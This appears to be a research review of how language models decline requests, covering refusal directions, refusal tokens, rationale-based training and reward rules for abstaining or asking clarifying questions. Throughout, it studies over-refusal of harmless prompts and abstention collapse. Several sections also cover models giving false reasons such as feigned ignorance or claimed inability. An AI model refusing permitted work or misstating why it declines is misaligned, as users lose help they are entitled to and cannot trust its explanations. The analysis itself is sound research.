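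The researchers checked whether the models declined each question, but not which reason they gave. A model might have refused to look up a fictional character's phone number to protect the character's privacy. If so, some of the "knowledge" refusals were objections.

There is evidence that the directions carry some information about the reason for a refusal, beyond its topic. Words like "privacy" and "illegal" separated the safety refusals from the knowledge refusals, which would not have happened if most of the knowledge refusals had been about privacy. Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind some of their directions, keeping the subject but changing the likely reason for refusal. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of capability-based refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had smaller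 effects and two had none.

Sensitive topics probably inflate the overlap of 0.70 to 0.79, but nobody has measured by how much. A direct test would use ordinary unanswerable questions, such as who ran a Welsh village post office in 1911, with controls that ask about well-documented people. Itai and colleagues' trivia questions come close, and their cosine with safety was 0.19, although the model, layers and safety prompts also differed. The overlap is probably lower for everyday questions, but the side effects of interventions suggest that it is above zero in at least some models.

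### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a refusal circuit that, as Itai and colleagues summarise it, is active by default and is suppressed by features that respond to familiar people or things. When those features respond to a name the model doesn't know enough about, the model makes something up. Abstention is therefore the default in this account, whereas refusal directions give the impression that something in an unanswerable question triggers it. The researchers supported their account with interventions that induced both refusals and fabricated answers.

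With a default circuit, training can increase abstention by strengthening the default, which would make the model decline more questions of every kind, or by making the familiarity features more accurate. "I don't know" training made Llama decline over half of Natural Questions without making its remaining answers more accurate, which looks more like a stronger default. A refusal direction doesn't show whether familiarity switches abstention off or unfamiliarity switches it on, because the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names is the same in both cases.

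Over-refusal may be less uniform than correct refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct harmless tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on text that sounded dangerous. Correct refusals of harmful requests followed much the same direction whatever the input, but the direction for mistaken refusals varied with the task. The cosine similarity between the mistaken-refusal and correct-refusal directions averaged only 0.41 at one of the layers where the correct-refusal direction was clearest.

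Maskey and colleagues found that weakening the general refusal direction suppressed correct refusals more than mistaken ones. An intervention specific to each task removed the mistaken refusals with less damage to the correct ones. Contrast examples may also need to cover different tasks, since teaching a model to translate a violent sentence might not teach it to analyse the sentiment of one. But Maskey and colleagues didn't train the model on such examples.

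### What geometry can say about training

In a simple case, the cosine can be used to predict how training a model to decline harmful prompts affects whether it declines unanswerable questions. Suppose the log-odds of declining are a weighted sum of the activations, and a developer trains the weights to decline harmful prompts and answer their matched controls. If each prompt and its control have equal influence on the update, each pair changes the weights in proportion to the safety direction, **d**<sub>S</sub>. The gap in log-odds between harmful prompts and their controls then grows in proportion to **d**<sub>S</sub> · **d**<sub>S</sub>. The gap between unanswerable and answerable questions grows in proportion to **d**<sub>S</sub> · **d**<sub>K</sub>, where **d**<sub>K</sub> is the knowledge direction.

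With the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1), these products are 10 and 8, so 80% of the gain carries over. When the directions have the same length, that share equals the cosine, so only 5% would carry over at a cosine of 0.05.

In this case, the carry-over would help the model tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones. But when Son and colleagues trained Llama on safety alone, nearly all the additional trivia questions it declined were ones it had answered correctly before. This doesn't disprove the prediction, because trivia questions differ from questions about invented people, but it shows that a high cosine doesn't guarantee a helpful effect.

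Refusal directions also do not capture a change in the general tendency to decline, which was the kind of interference in the worked example. If training shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, the shift cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other. The directions and the cosine between them stay the same even if the model now declines far more often.

Son and colleagues' figures show that the cosine can reveal little about behaviour. Training on knowledge and then safety more than halved Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts, but the cosine fell only from 0.71 to 0.70. In Llama, reversing the order of training made the model refuse most harmless prompts, but the accuracy of probes transferred between knowledge and safety changed by at most about 2 percentage points.

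Du and Hu compared six models with their base versions, before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant. The cosine similarity between the vectors for recognising impossible maths questions and for safety refusal was on average only 0.037 higher after tuning. The two were already largely separate before developers taught the models to refuse, so a shared refusal signal probably didn't create the separation. Because the comparison covers only recognition, it can't show whether a shared signal brought the behaviours themselves closer together.

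Interventions give more direct evidence of cause and effect, but they change one direction in a finished model, while training changes many weights at once and may produce the same behaviour in another way. Mahmoud and colleagues' method of protecting refusal features during fine-tuning is some evidence that internal measurements can still help developers prevent interference. Overlap can also suggest which behaviours to test together. In Joad and colleagues' data, for example, the cosine between questions with no determinate answer and requests beyond the model's abilities was 0.80, so a developer who trains one has reason to check the other. None of these studies tested whether overlap measured before a training run predicts how much that run will interfere with other behaviours.

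## Labelling the reason and wording the response to match

A developer can make the training signal clearer without first settling how far a network's mechanisms for declining from uncertainty and from objection overlap. They can label each training example with the reason to decline, and they can have the response state that reason. They can do either one alone, since the label can stay hidden from the user and a response can state a reason without a label.

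### Labelling the examples

For each prompt, annotators should record every reason to decline that applies, or record that the model should comply. Suppose they label a text-only model's refusal to produce a graphic image as "cannot draw" but don't record that the content policy also prohibits it. If the developer later adds an image tool and deletes the examples with that label, nothing in the data will mark the request as prohibited.

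If several reasons apply, a workable rule is to start with the one the user can do least about. This usually means putting an objection first, then a missing ability, then missing knowledge, then a missing detail. For example, someone who asks a text-only model to transcribe a recording but forgets to attach it should learn first that the model can't process audio, so they don't attach the file for nothing. The exception is an objection that depends on something the user hasn't said, where it is better to ask than to assume the worst.

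Each reason also needs its own contrast examples:

| Reason | Request to decline | Contrast example | Response that gives the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Summarise the attached contract, with no file attached | The same request with the file | "There's no file attached. Could you add the contract?" |
| Missing knowledge | Who ran a small Welsh village's post office in 1911? | Who was the British prime minister in 1911? | "I don't know who ran it. The county archive may have a record." |
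| Missing ability | Draw a cat, from a text-only model | Describe a cat for an illustrator | "I only produce text, so I can't draw one, but I can describe it." |
| Objection | Tips for getting away with shoplifting | Ways for a shop to reduce theft | "Shoplifting is theft, so I won't help with it." |

Contrast examples for one reason may not protect the others, as the rise in declined trivia questions after Son and colleagues' safety training showed.

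### A token for each reason

Jain and colleagues made the label part of the response. Their method has four steps:

1. Before training, put a special token in front of every response. Ordinary answers get a "respond" token, and refusals get one of five refusal tokens according to the reason.
2. Train the model on these responses, so that it learns to predict the right token first and then write a response that fits it.
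3. When a user sends a request, read off the probability that the model gives to each of the six tokens before it writes any words.
4. Set a threshold for each category to be adjusted. If the most probable refusal token belongs to one of those categories and exceeds its threshold, start the response with it, even if the respond token is more probable. Otherwise use the most probable token.

Suppose the model responds to a vague request by assigning a probability of 0.55 to the respond token, 0.30 to the token for incomplete requests, and 0.15 to the other four refusal tokens combined. By default, the model answers. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.25 for incomplete requests, the model points out what is missing instead. The developer can make the model more likely to point out gaps without changing the threshold for safety.

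The five tokens match the categories of CoCoNot, which together contain 26 subcategories. Its test set has 1,000 requests that a model should decline and 379 that it should answer.

To see whether the categories were independent, Jain and colleagues blocked one refusal token at a time. This reduced refusals in that token's category and had little effect on the others. The exception was "humanising" requests, which treat the model as a person. Many of these had other problems, so the model often declined them with a different token. For example, it could turn down a request for stock tips because it lacked current prices, couldn't see the user's portfolio or shouldn't give financial advice.

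They also made two categories more sensitive and compared the result with making a single shared refusal token more sensitive. All figures except F1 are percentages of requests declined.

| Setting | F1 | Humanising | Indeterminate | Incomplete | Unsupported | Unsafe | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85 | 86 | 89 | 85 | 99 | 12 |
| Separate tokens, threshold of 0.1 for humanising and indeterminate | 0.946 | 90 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 99 | 12 |
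| Shared token, threshold of 0.1 | 0.938 | 94 | 89 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 23 |

F1 combines the share of the model's refusals that were warranted with the share of warranted refusals that it made. A perfect model scores 1, but a model that declined every request in this test would still score 0.84 because most of the requests should be declined, so small differences in F1 can matter.

With separate tokens, refusals rose by 5 and 8 points in the two chosen categories, while mistaken refusals of contrast prompts barely changed. With a shared token, refusals rose in every category, but mistaken refusals also rose, from 13% before the threshold was applied to 23% after. This comparison is the study's best evidence for separate labels. Changing a threshold also doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the interference that further training might cause.

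The control was imperfect. Refusals of unsupported requests, which ask for something beyond the model's abilities, rose by 4 points even though Jain and colleagues had not changed the threshold for them. The extra refusals probably came with one of the two tokens that had become easier to trigger, and so with the wrong reason. The researchers also chose the new threshold using the test prompts, so the gain would probably be smaller on unseen prompts.

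Changing the refusal threshold can't give the model knowledge it lacks. In the paper's example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The model corrects the mistake and names H. G. Wells when the threshold is low, but replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when it is high.

### What the tokens and contrast examples each contribute

Contrast examples helped even though there was only one for every ten refusals. Adding them without any tokens raised F1 from 0.900 to 0.918. Adding a shared token raised it further to 0.940, and using separate tokens instead raised it to 0.935. Separate tokens made the model no more accurate by default than a shared token, so their main benefit is the control they allow after training.

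The tokens also seem to need the contrast examples. Adding a token reduced mistaken refusals of contrast prompts when Jain and colleagues included contrast examples in training, but not when they trained on refusals alone. A token can mark a decision between declining and answering, but the model still needs training examples of close cases on both sides to learn where the line is. The drawback of the contrast examples was that the model without tokens declined fewer incomplete requests, 87% instead of 92%.

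A shared token raised F1 about as much in Llama-3.1 8B, from 0.920 to 0.944. In a Mistral model, it raised F1 only from 0.936 to 0.939, and the model mistakenly refused contrast prompts slightly more often.

The token doesn't fully determine what follows. In one test, about 3% of responses that began with a refusal token went on to answer, often after a disclaimer that the model has no personal opinions. About 14% of those that began with the respond token declined anyway. On XSTest, Jain and colleagues turned off all five refusal tokens and the model still refused 72.5% of unsafe prompts, down from 88.5%. That is reassuring if someone turns the tokens off by mistake, but it also means a developer can't rely on the tokens alone to control whether the model refuses.

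### Training on the reason without the stock refusal

A token changes the label but not the wording of a refusal, and stock wording can itself lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Earlier experiments that forced a trained model to begin with a refusal phrase had suggested this. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim tested what happens when models learn the phrase during training.

They took 256 harmful requests with refusals and split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explained the problem. They then wrote several versions of each response, mixed the set for each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and trained a separate model on each mix. The starting models had no instruction tuning, so they had not already learned to refuse.

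Each cell gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that look dangerous, so higher is better there. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Training response | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then rationale | 39 / 49 | 41 / 55 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
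| Stock statement alone | 48 / 56 | 44 / 53 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| Rationale, then stock statement | 60 / 60 | 54 / 60 | 2 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| Rationale alone | 71 / 75 | 60 / 77 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 6 |
| Rationale alone, without naming the requested action | 66 / 69 | 60 / 79 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested action | 80 / 83 | 72 / 85 | 4 / 6 | 5 / 8 |

When the stock statement came first, the Llama model answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It answered 71% when trained on rationales alone, and 80% when the rationales named the requested action. One model trained with stock statements refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while its counterpart trained on rationales explained how but still refused to help blow up a house.

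Safety got slightly worse. Mistral complied with 8% of MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on the most specific rationales, compared with none when the stock statement came first. With GPT-5.1 as the judge instead, rationales alone and full refusals differed by at most 3 points. The two versions did about equally well on four other benchmarks, which include attempts to trick models into complying. The tradeoff looks good for most uses, though a developer worried about rare but catastrophic requests might not accept even a small rise in compliance.

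Response length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a stock statement, most of the benefit remained. The pattern also held in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Repetition seems to matter as well as the words themselves. With "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the Llama model answered only 44% of the XSTest prompts, nearly as few as with the stock refusal. It answered 55% with 15 differently worded statements in place of the single stock one. Apparently, even a friendly fixed opening can become a cue for refusing if it appears mainly on refusals.

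A model can also learn to associate the opening with particular words. In one version, only refusals of requests containing "shoot" began with a stock statement. The resulting model answered 72% of harmless requests about shooting, such as photography questions, compared with 88% for the model trained on rationales alone. It answered requests about drugs as often as before. The result for "money" was less clear, because the model answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever keyword had the stock statement.

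Jain and colleagues' refusal token helped even though it is also a fixed opening, probably because their method differed in two ways. They put a respond token in front of ordinary answers, which made the first token a choice between refusing and responding, and their best models also had contrast examples. Without contrast examples, the token did not reduce mistaken refusals, which fits this explanation.

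Kim and Kim tested only harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, so their results don't show whether dropping the stock statement would help a model tell harmful requests from unanswerable ones. Dropping it probably wouldn't make the model worse at this. If safety refusals begin by naming the specific harm, and replies that ask for a missing file begin by naming the file, training can no longer make both more common by making one opening more likely. "I don't know" is also a stock phrase, so with the same approach, abstentions would say in the first sentence what specifically the model doesn't know, and their wording would vary.

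### Why the stated reason should be the true one

A stated reason helps the user only if it is accurate. If a model objects to writing a phishing email but replies that it is "unable to write emails", the user can't tell that the request was the problem, and may look for a different assistant, wait for an upgrade or assume that a paid version would do it. Someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a security trainer who needs a sample for a class, also loses the chance to explain it.

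The false reason also causes problems in training, because it rewards the model for denying an ability it has. If the developer later gives the model an email tool and adds examples in which it says it can write and send emails, those examples will contradict the phishing refusal. Training the model to describe its abilities correctly could then weaken the refusal too. "Phishing is fraud, so I won't write this" avoids this conflict because it stays true whatever tools the model gains.

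False reasons also make the developer's records inaccurate. A team that decides which tools to build next by counting how often the model says it lacks a capability would count the phishing refusal as demand for an email tool.

"I can't" can be an honest way to refuse. When a bank clerk says "I can't give you her balance", nobody thinks the clerk is unable to read the screen. The phrase misleads when the listener can't tell whether it means inability or refusal, which is often the case with a language model because people know less about what it can do. Giving the reason removes this ambiguity more reliably than changing "can't" to "won't". "I can't help with this because it would be fraud" is clear, while "I won't help with this" leaves the user to guess why.

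### How often models claim inability when they object

Outright false claims of inability seem to be rare for plainly harmful requests. Li and colleagues classified 1% of non-compliant responses, about 25 of some 2,500, as appeals to a lack of capacity. Their definition was broad, covering missing tools, missing data and the model's lack of a body, feelings or personhood. Some of these claims may have been true.

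Vague refusals are a much bigger problem. Another 23% of the responses gave no reason. This group includes a plain "I can't assist with that", because "can't" could mean that the model is unable or unwilling. Users can usually guess which it is when they have asked for a weapon, but not when the request is borderline.

Good evidence is scarcer on sensitive topics that are not plainly harmful, where a model might have more reason to be evasive. *Refusal Steering* (2025) defines "feigned ignorance" as avoiding a subject by claiming not to know well-documented facts, and gives the example of a response that claims ignorance of the basics of evolution. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), an exploratory study of a single case, describes refusals on topics related to the model's provider. Rewording the questions brought similar refusals, which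 suggests that particular keywords did not trigger them. The study also argues that missing information alone could not explain the refusals, but a single case can't show how common they are.

The human taxidermy example from Joad and colleagues shows that a model can still refuse a request but give a different reason, so a developer who retrains a model should compare its stated reasons as well as whether it refuses.

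### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec describes three kinds of risk. The first is that the model misunderstands the goal, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The second is that the model understands the task but makes mistakes, for instance about the dose of a medicine, so it should express uncertainty. The third is that the instruction is harmful, which may call for a refusal or a "safe completion", a response that helps with the underlying need but leaves out the harmful details.

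A preference dataset with one refusal label can't represent these distinctions. To train a model to follow such rules, a developer has to add the reason back to the data, either as a label or in the wording of the preferred response.

OpenAI's guidance on giving reasons has changed. The earlier version, which *SpecEval* reproduces, said a refusal should normally be one sentence and never preachy. One test prompt in the study asked for a message to a marketing manager from someone posing as a recruiter. Claude 3.7 replied that this was phishing and listed what was wrong with it, and Gemini 2 called the request dangerous and unethical. *SpecEval* marked both replies as violations for being judgemental. GPT-4.1 passed with "Sorry, I can't assist with that request", which gives no reason. A reward based on that rule would have taught models to leave the reason out.

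In September 2025 OpenAI replaced this style with safe completion, which according to its *Model Release Notes* should make responses "more helpful and transparent" around safety boundaries. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The Model Spec describes how models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow it.

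### When to leave the reason out

Sometimes a model should decline without explaining why. A company that builds a customer service assistant may give it confidential instructions, such as not to discuss a pending lawsuit. OpenAI tells its models to be explicit when they can't fulfil an instruction, but makes an exception for privileged information. The user may not know that the company's instructions exist, so a full explanation could reveal what the company wanted to protect.

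An explanation can also hurt the person who receives it. Li and colleagues found that around 40% of refusals to prompts about suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, since people in this position may already feel ashamed. Li and colleagues also found responses that presumed too much about the user. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that a user with thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. The study did not test how users react to such responses, but its findings are a good reason to explain refusals in terms of the request rather than the user's character.

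A third argument is that a precise explanation might help someone rephrase a harmful request until it succeeds. This has some force for the most dangerous subjects, where the details of a policy could show which parts of a recipe matter. It is weak for shoplifting, since the user already knows that theft is the problem. Refusing without giving a reason also encourages people to try again.

None of these arguments justifies giving a false reason. A model that objects to a question can withhold its reason by saying "I can't discuss that here", but saying "I have no information about that" is a lie if it does have the information. A carelessly built dataset would mix such lies with honest abstentions. The training label should record the real reason even when the response leaves it out. A refusal token suits this well because the developer can log it and remove it before the user sees the response.

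Rationale-only training has the opposite problem, since its responses give a reason but may never say that the model is declining. "It is highly illegal and dangerous" is a clear enough refusal when someone asks how to blow up a house, but in a long reply to a complicated request, the user might not notice that the model has left something out. Putting a plain refusal after the rationale is a reasonable compromise. Llama scored 11 points lower on XSTest with this order than with the rationale alone, but 21 points higher than with the refusal first.

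### What finer labels cost

People disagree about fine distinctions, and von Recum and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate agreement with 16 categories. In Li and colleagues' study, two co-authors chose from only four labels (ethics, policy, lack of capacity and no reason) and agreed on the stated reason for every non-compliant response in a sample of 100. They had also revised the definitions over three rounds of practice, and they labelled the reason the response gave, which is easier than judging what the reason should have been. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, then matched the agreed labels for 72 of the 77 non-compliant responses. Coarse labels with clear definitions therefore seem practical for a large dataset.

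Fine categories also contain few examples. If CoCoNot's 1,000 contrast examples were spread evenly over its 26 subcategories, each would get about 38. The test set's 379 contrast prompts would give each about 15. With 15 prompts, a measured over-refusal rate of 12% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a developer could easily mistake noise for interference.

A model with separate labels can also choose the wrong one. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from supplied documents, treats deciding when to decline and identifying the reason as separate skills. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the cases it should have declined, but it identified the right category of problem in only 54.1% and refused over 60% of the answerable questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did well at both on the same questions. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but a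 developer still has to measure the two skills separately.

Wrong labels can make the results look better than they are. Jain and colleagues found that their model with separate tokens refused 12% of the harmless prompts in XSTest outright, compared with 16% for their model with a shared token. When they read the responses, they saw that the model with separate tokens had sometimes declined and given a reason unrelated to safety, and that the GPT-4 judge had counted those responses as answers. Part of the apparent drop in over-refusal therefore came from miscounting these refusals.

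The most serious risk is that a developer acts on a wrong label. If the model labels some dangerous requests as beyond its abilities, and the developer blocks the token for that label after adding a new tool, the model may start to carry those requests out. Putting the objection first when both reasons apply reduces this risk, as does rerunning the safety tests after every change to a threshold, even one unrelated to safety.

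Given these drawbacks, it makes sense to start with a few broad reasons, such as the four in the table of contrast examples, and to split one only when the two halves need different wording, contrast examples or thresholds. A missing file and a missing location can share a label, because in both cases the model should ask for what it needs. A missing file and an unreadable one probably need separate labels, because the user can attach a missing file but may not be able to fix an unreadable one.

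## Giving each behaviour its own reward

Labels and wording mainly affect which reason a model gives for declining. How often it declines depends on how the reward for declining compares with the rewards for its other options. That comparison depends on how likely the model is to be right for a factual question, what the user might mean for an ambiguous request, and what people might do with the answer for a dangerous one. A developer can work out a rule for when to decline in each case, then check how far a shared reward would push the model away from it.

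### When to abstain

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for factual questions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is how confident the developer wants the model to be before it answers. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

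*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so a model needs three right answers to make up for each wrong one. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which actually corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) At *t* = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. At *t* = 0, errors cost nothing and guessing always pays. Nearly all the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked score models this way.

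The rule depends on accurate marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a grader that looks for an exact match can reject a valid answer missing from its list. If it rejects one right answer in ten, a model trained at *t* = 0.75 should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.83.

### When to ask

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the right reading earns 1 point and the wrong one earns 0, guessing the more likely reading earns 0.6 on average. If the model asks and the user replies, it can earn the full point minus *c*, the penalty for the extra turn. It should ask if *c* is below 0.4. With a 95/5 split, it should ask only if *c* is below 0.05.

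This assumes that the model will succeed once it knows what the user means. Asking helps less on tasks that the model does badly. If it succeeds only 70% of the time, asking changes the expected reward from 0.42 to 0.7 − *c*, so the penalty *c* for asking must be below 0.28. Asking helps more when a wrong guess does damage. If deleting the wrong folder loses 3 points, guessing at 60/40 has an expected reward of −0.6, and almost any question is worth asking.

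The developer has to choose *c*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) set it at 0.03 per question in a simulated clinic, so a decision worth 0.90 earned 0.81 if the model asked three questions first. Real users may be less patient than simulated ones.

### When to refuse

Consider a user who asks how thieves steal cars. A novelist or a worried owner might ask this, and so might a thief. Suppose a full technical guide is worth 1 point to a legitimate user and does 40 points of harm if a thief reads it. A general overview is worth 0.6 and does 2 points of harm, and a refusal is worth 0. If the chance of misuse is *m*, the expected values are

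- full guide: (1 − *m*) − 40*m* = 1 − 41*m*
- overview: 0.6(1 − *m*) − 2*m* = 0.6 − 2.6*m*

The full guide is best if *m* is below about 1%, the overview from there up to 23%, and refusal above that. If the model could only give the full guide or refuse, it should refuse above 2.4%. The overview therefore lets it give useful partial help when *m* is between 2.4% and 23%, where it would otherwise have to refuse.

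The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's policy has a similar structure. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the policy allows a broad overview of common car theft methods if the user hasn't stated a harmful purpose, but nothing more specific.

### What a shared bonus does

Now suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for any response that declines, and that it counts an overview as help.

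| Decision | Correct rule | Rule with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a factual question at *t* = 0.75 | Confidence above 0.75 | Confidence above 0.825 |
| Ask about a request with a 60/40 split | Question costs less than 0.4 | Question costs less than 0.7 |
| Ask about a request with only one reading | Never | Question costs less than 0.3 |
| Give the car theft overview instead of refusing | Misuse below 23% | Misuse below 12% |

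If the model's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.825 would make it stop answering three in ten of the questions it used to answer, and it would have got about 79% of those right. In general the threshold rises by 0.3 × (1 − *t*), so the increase is largest where errors matter least.

The bonus does more harm when it applies to clarifying questions. If a question carries a penalty of 0.1, the model earns 1.2 by asking something pointless about an attached contract before summarising it, but only 1 by summarising it straight away. If every question earns the bonus, the model can gain 0.2 a turn for as long as the user keeps replying.

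A shared penalty has the opposite effect. If a developer tries to reduce over-refusal by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for every response that declines, the model should answer factual questions once its confidence reaches 0.675. It should also guess at the 60/40 request unless asking a question lowers the reward by less than 0.1.

Wei and colleagues came close to testing such a bonus in TruthRL, where they varied the reward for abstaining. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1, which gives a threshold of 0.5 when abstaining earns 0. The test questions came from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and the model could consult retrieved documents.

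| Reward for abstaining | Threshold implied by the rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points and reduced right answers by 6.1, so about 63% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. The rule predicts this for questions on which the model is between 50% and 75% confident. However, the rule predicts the direction of the reward's effect more reliably than its size. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers, which fits the rule less well. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that changing this reward barely affected how many questions a model answered.

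### Training models to abstain

Reinforcement learning often rewards only right answers, which is the case *t* = 0. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then tested them on questions with no determinate answer, such as word problems that lacked a necessary number. All four became less likely to respond that they didn't know. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate on one set of problems fell from 30% to 8%.

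Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. The same model now declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in that set. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on maths. Its accuracy on school maths fell from 90% to 85%, but didn't change on another maths test. But when unanswerable problems made up half of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on solvable problems was 25%, compared with 36% with none.

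All the answerable test questions were about maths, so the results don't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could answer. The reward teaches a model only to recognise impossible questions. If the model knows a problem has a solution, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so it should still guess.

TruthRL's three-valued reward also covers abstention from ignorance, and it seems to keep that abstention from spreading to other kinds of questions. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG's factual questions and tested them on school maths. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels declined 91% of the maths problems and got 2% right. The TruthRL model declined 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

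However, a fixed penalty sets a single threshold, and a developer might want 0.5 for trivia and 0.9 for medicine. Pan and colleagues made the reward for abstaining 1 − 2*p̂*, where *p̂* is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are right. This doubles the difference in reward between abstaining and answering, which gives a stronger signal, but the two rewards are still equal when *p̂* is 0.5.

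One alternative is to state the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for benchmarks, but models have been slow to learn to follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning left models insensitive to the stated threshold and GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success, with fine control over the threshold and little loss of general ability.

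### When error penalties make a model give up

An error penalty can also make a model abstain on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points overall. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering on 500 easy questions outside the training set fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time.

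They repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. The penalties on hard questions had therefore reduced answering everywhere, just as training on harmful prompts alone raised the general tendency *b* in the worked example. Once a model almost never answers, training has few answers to reward, and the push back towards answering nearly vanishes. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Che and colleagues proved that the pull from this penalty vanishes at the same rate. A larger Qwen model also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

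They designed the training mixture to cause a collapse, and the model had to choose between answering and declining with its first token, so this setup is close to a worst case. Wei and colleagues avoided collapse, perhaps because their models got enough of the training questions right. But *KARL* (2026) reports irreversible over-abstention with the same three reward values. To limit this, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) lowers the reward for declining whenever a model declines more often than its estimated ability would justify.

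The training algorithm can also cancel the developer's choice of penalty. The one used for TruthRL subtracts the average reward for a question from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one scores −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 3, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. A right answer in its place would score +2.6. So when a model rarely answers, right and wrong answers count equally and the threshold moves to 0.5, whatever the penalty.

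Che and colleagues recommend separating confidence from the decision to answer. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence *c*. The penalty is (1 − *c*)² if the answer is right and *c*² if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when *c* equals the model's real chance of being right, so training rewards calibration. The developer applies a confidence threshold for answering only when people use the model, and can change it without retraining.

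The model also needs a reward for being right. On a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, an honest confidence report loses 0.21 on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Che and colleagues gave correctness twice the weight of calibration. In the small model, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its activations and did not test whether it could state its confidence in words.

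*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at a similar reward by averaging the abstention rule over every possible threshold. Confidence rewards can still make a model abstain almost every time. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a reward based on squared error raised a Qwen model's abstention rate from 3% to 99%, and one based on logarithms did the same. A third reward kept the rate below 1%.

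### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, judge a clarifying question by simulating the rest of the conversation:

1. Take a question to which different people expect different answers, such as one about "football".
2. Have the model write several candidate responses, some of which answer directly and some of which ask what the user means.
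3. For each clarifying question, simulate a reply from each kind of user and let the model answer them.
4. Score each candidate by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected, and prefer the direct answer if there is a tie.

If three in five users mean soccer and the other two mean American football, a direct answer about soccer scores 0.6. A good clarifying question can score 1, but asking which year the user means would help nobody.

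For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this improved the match between answers and what users wanted by 4 to 5% compared with standard preferences. It also made a model about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask.

The tie rule discourages pointless questions but puts no other penalty on asking. With enough simulated users, a model would learn to ask even if only 1% of those users meant something unusual. A developer who wants the 60/40 rule also has to subtract a penalty for each question.

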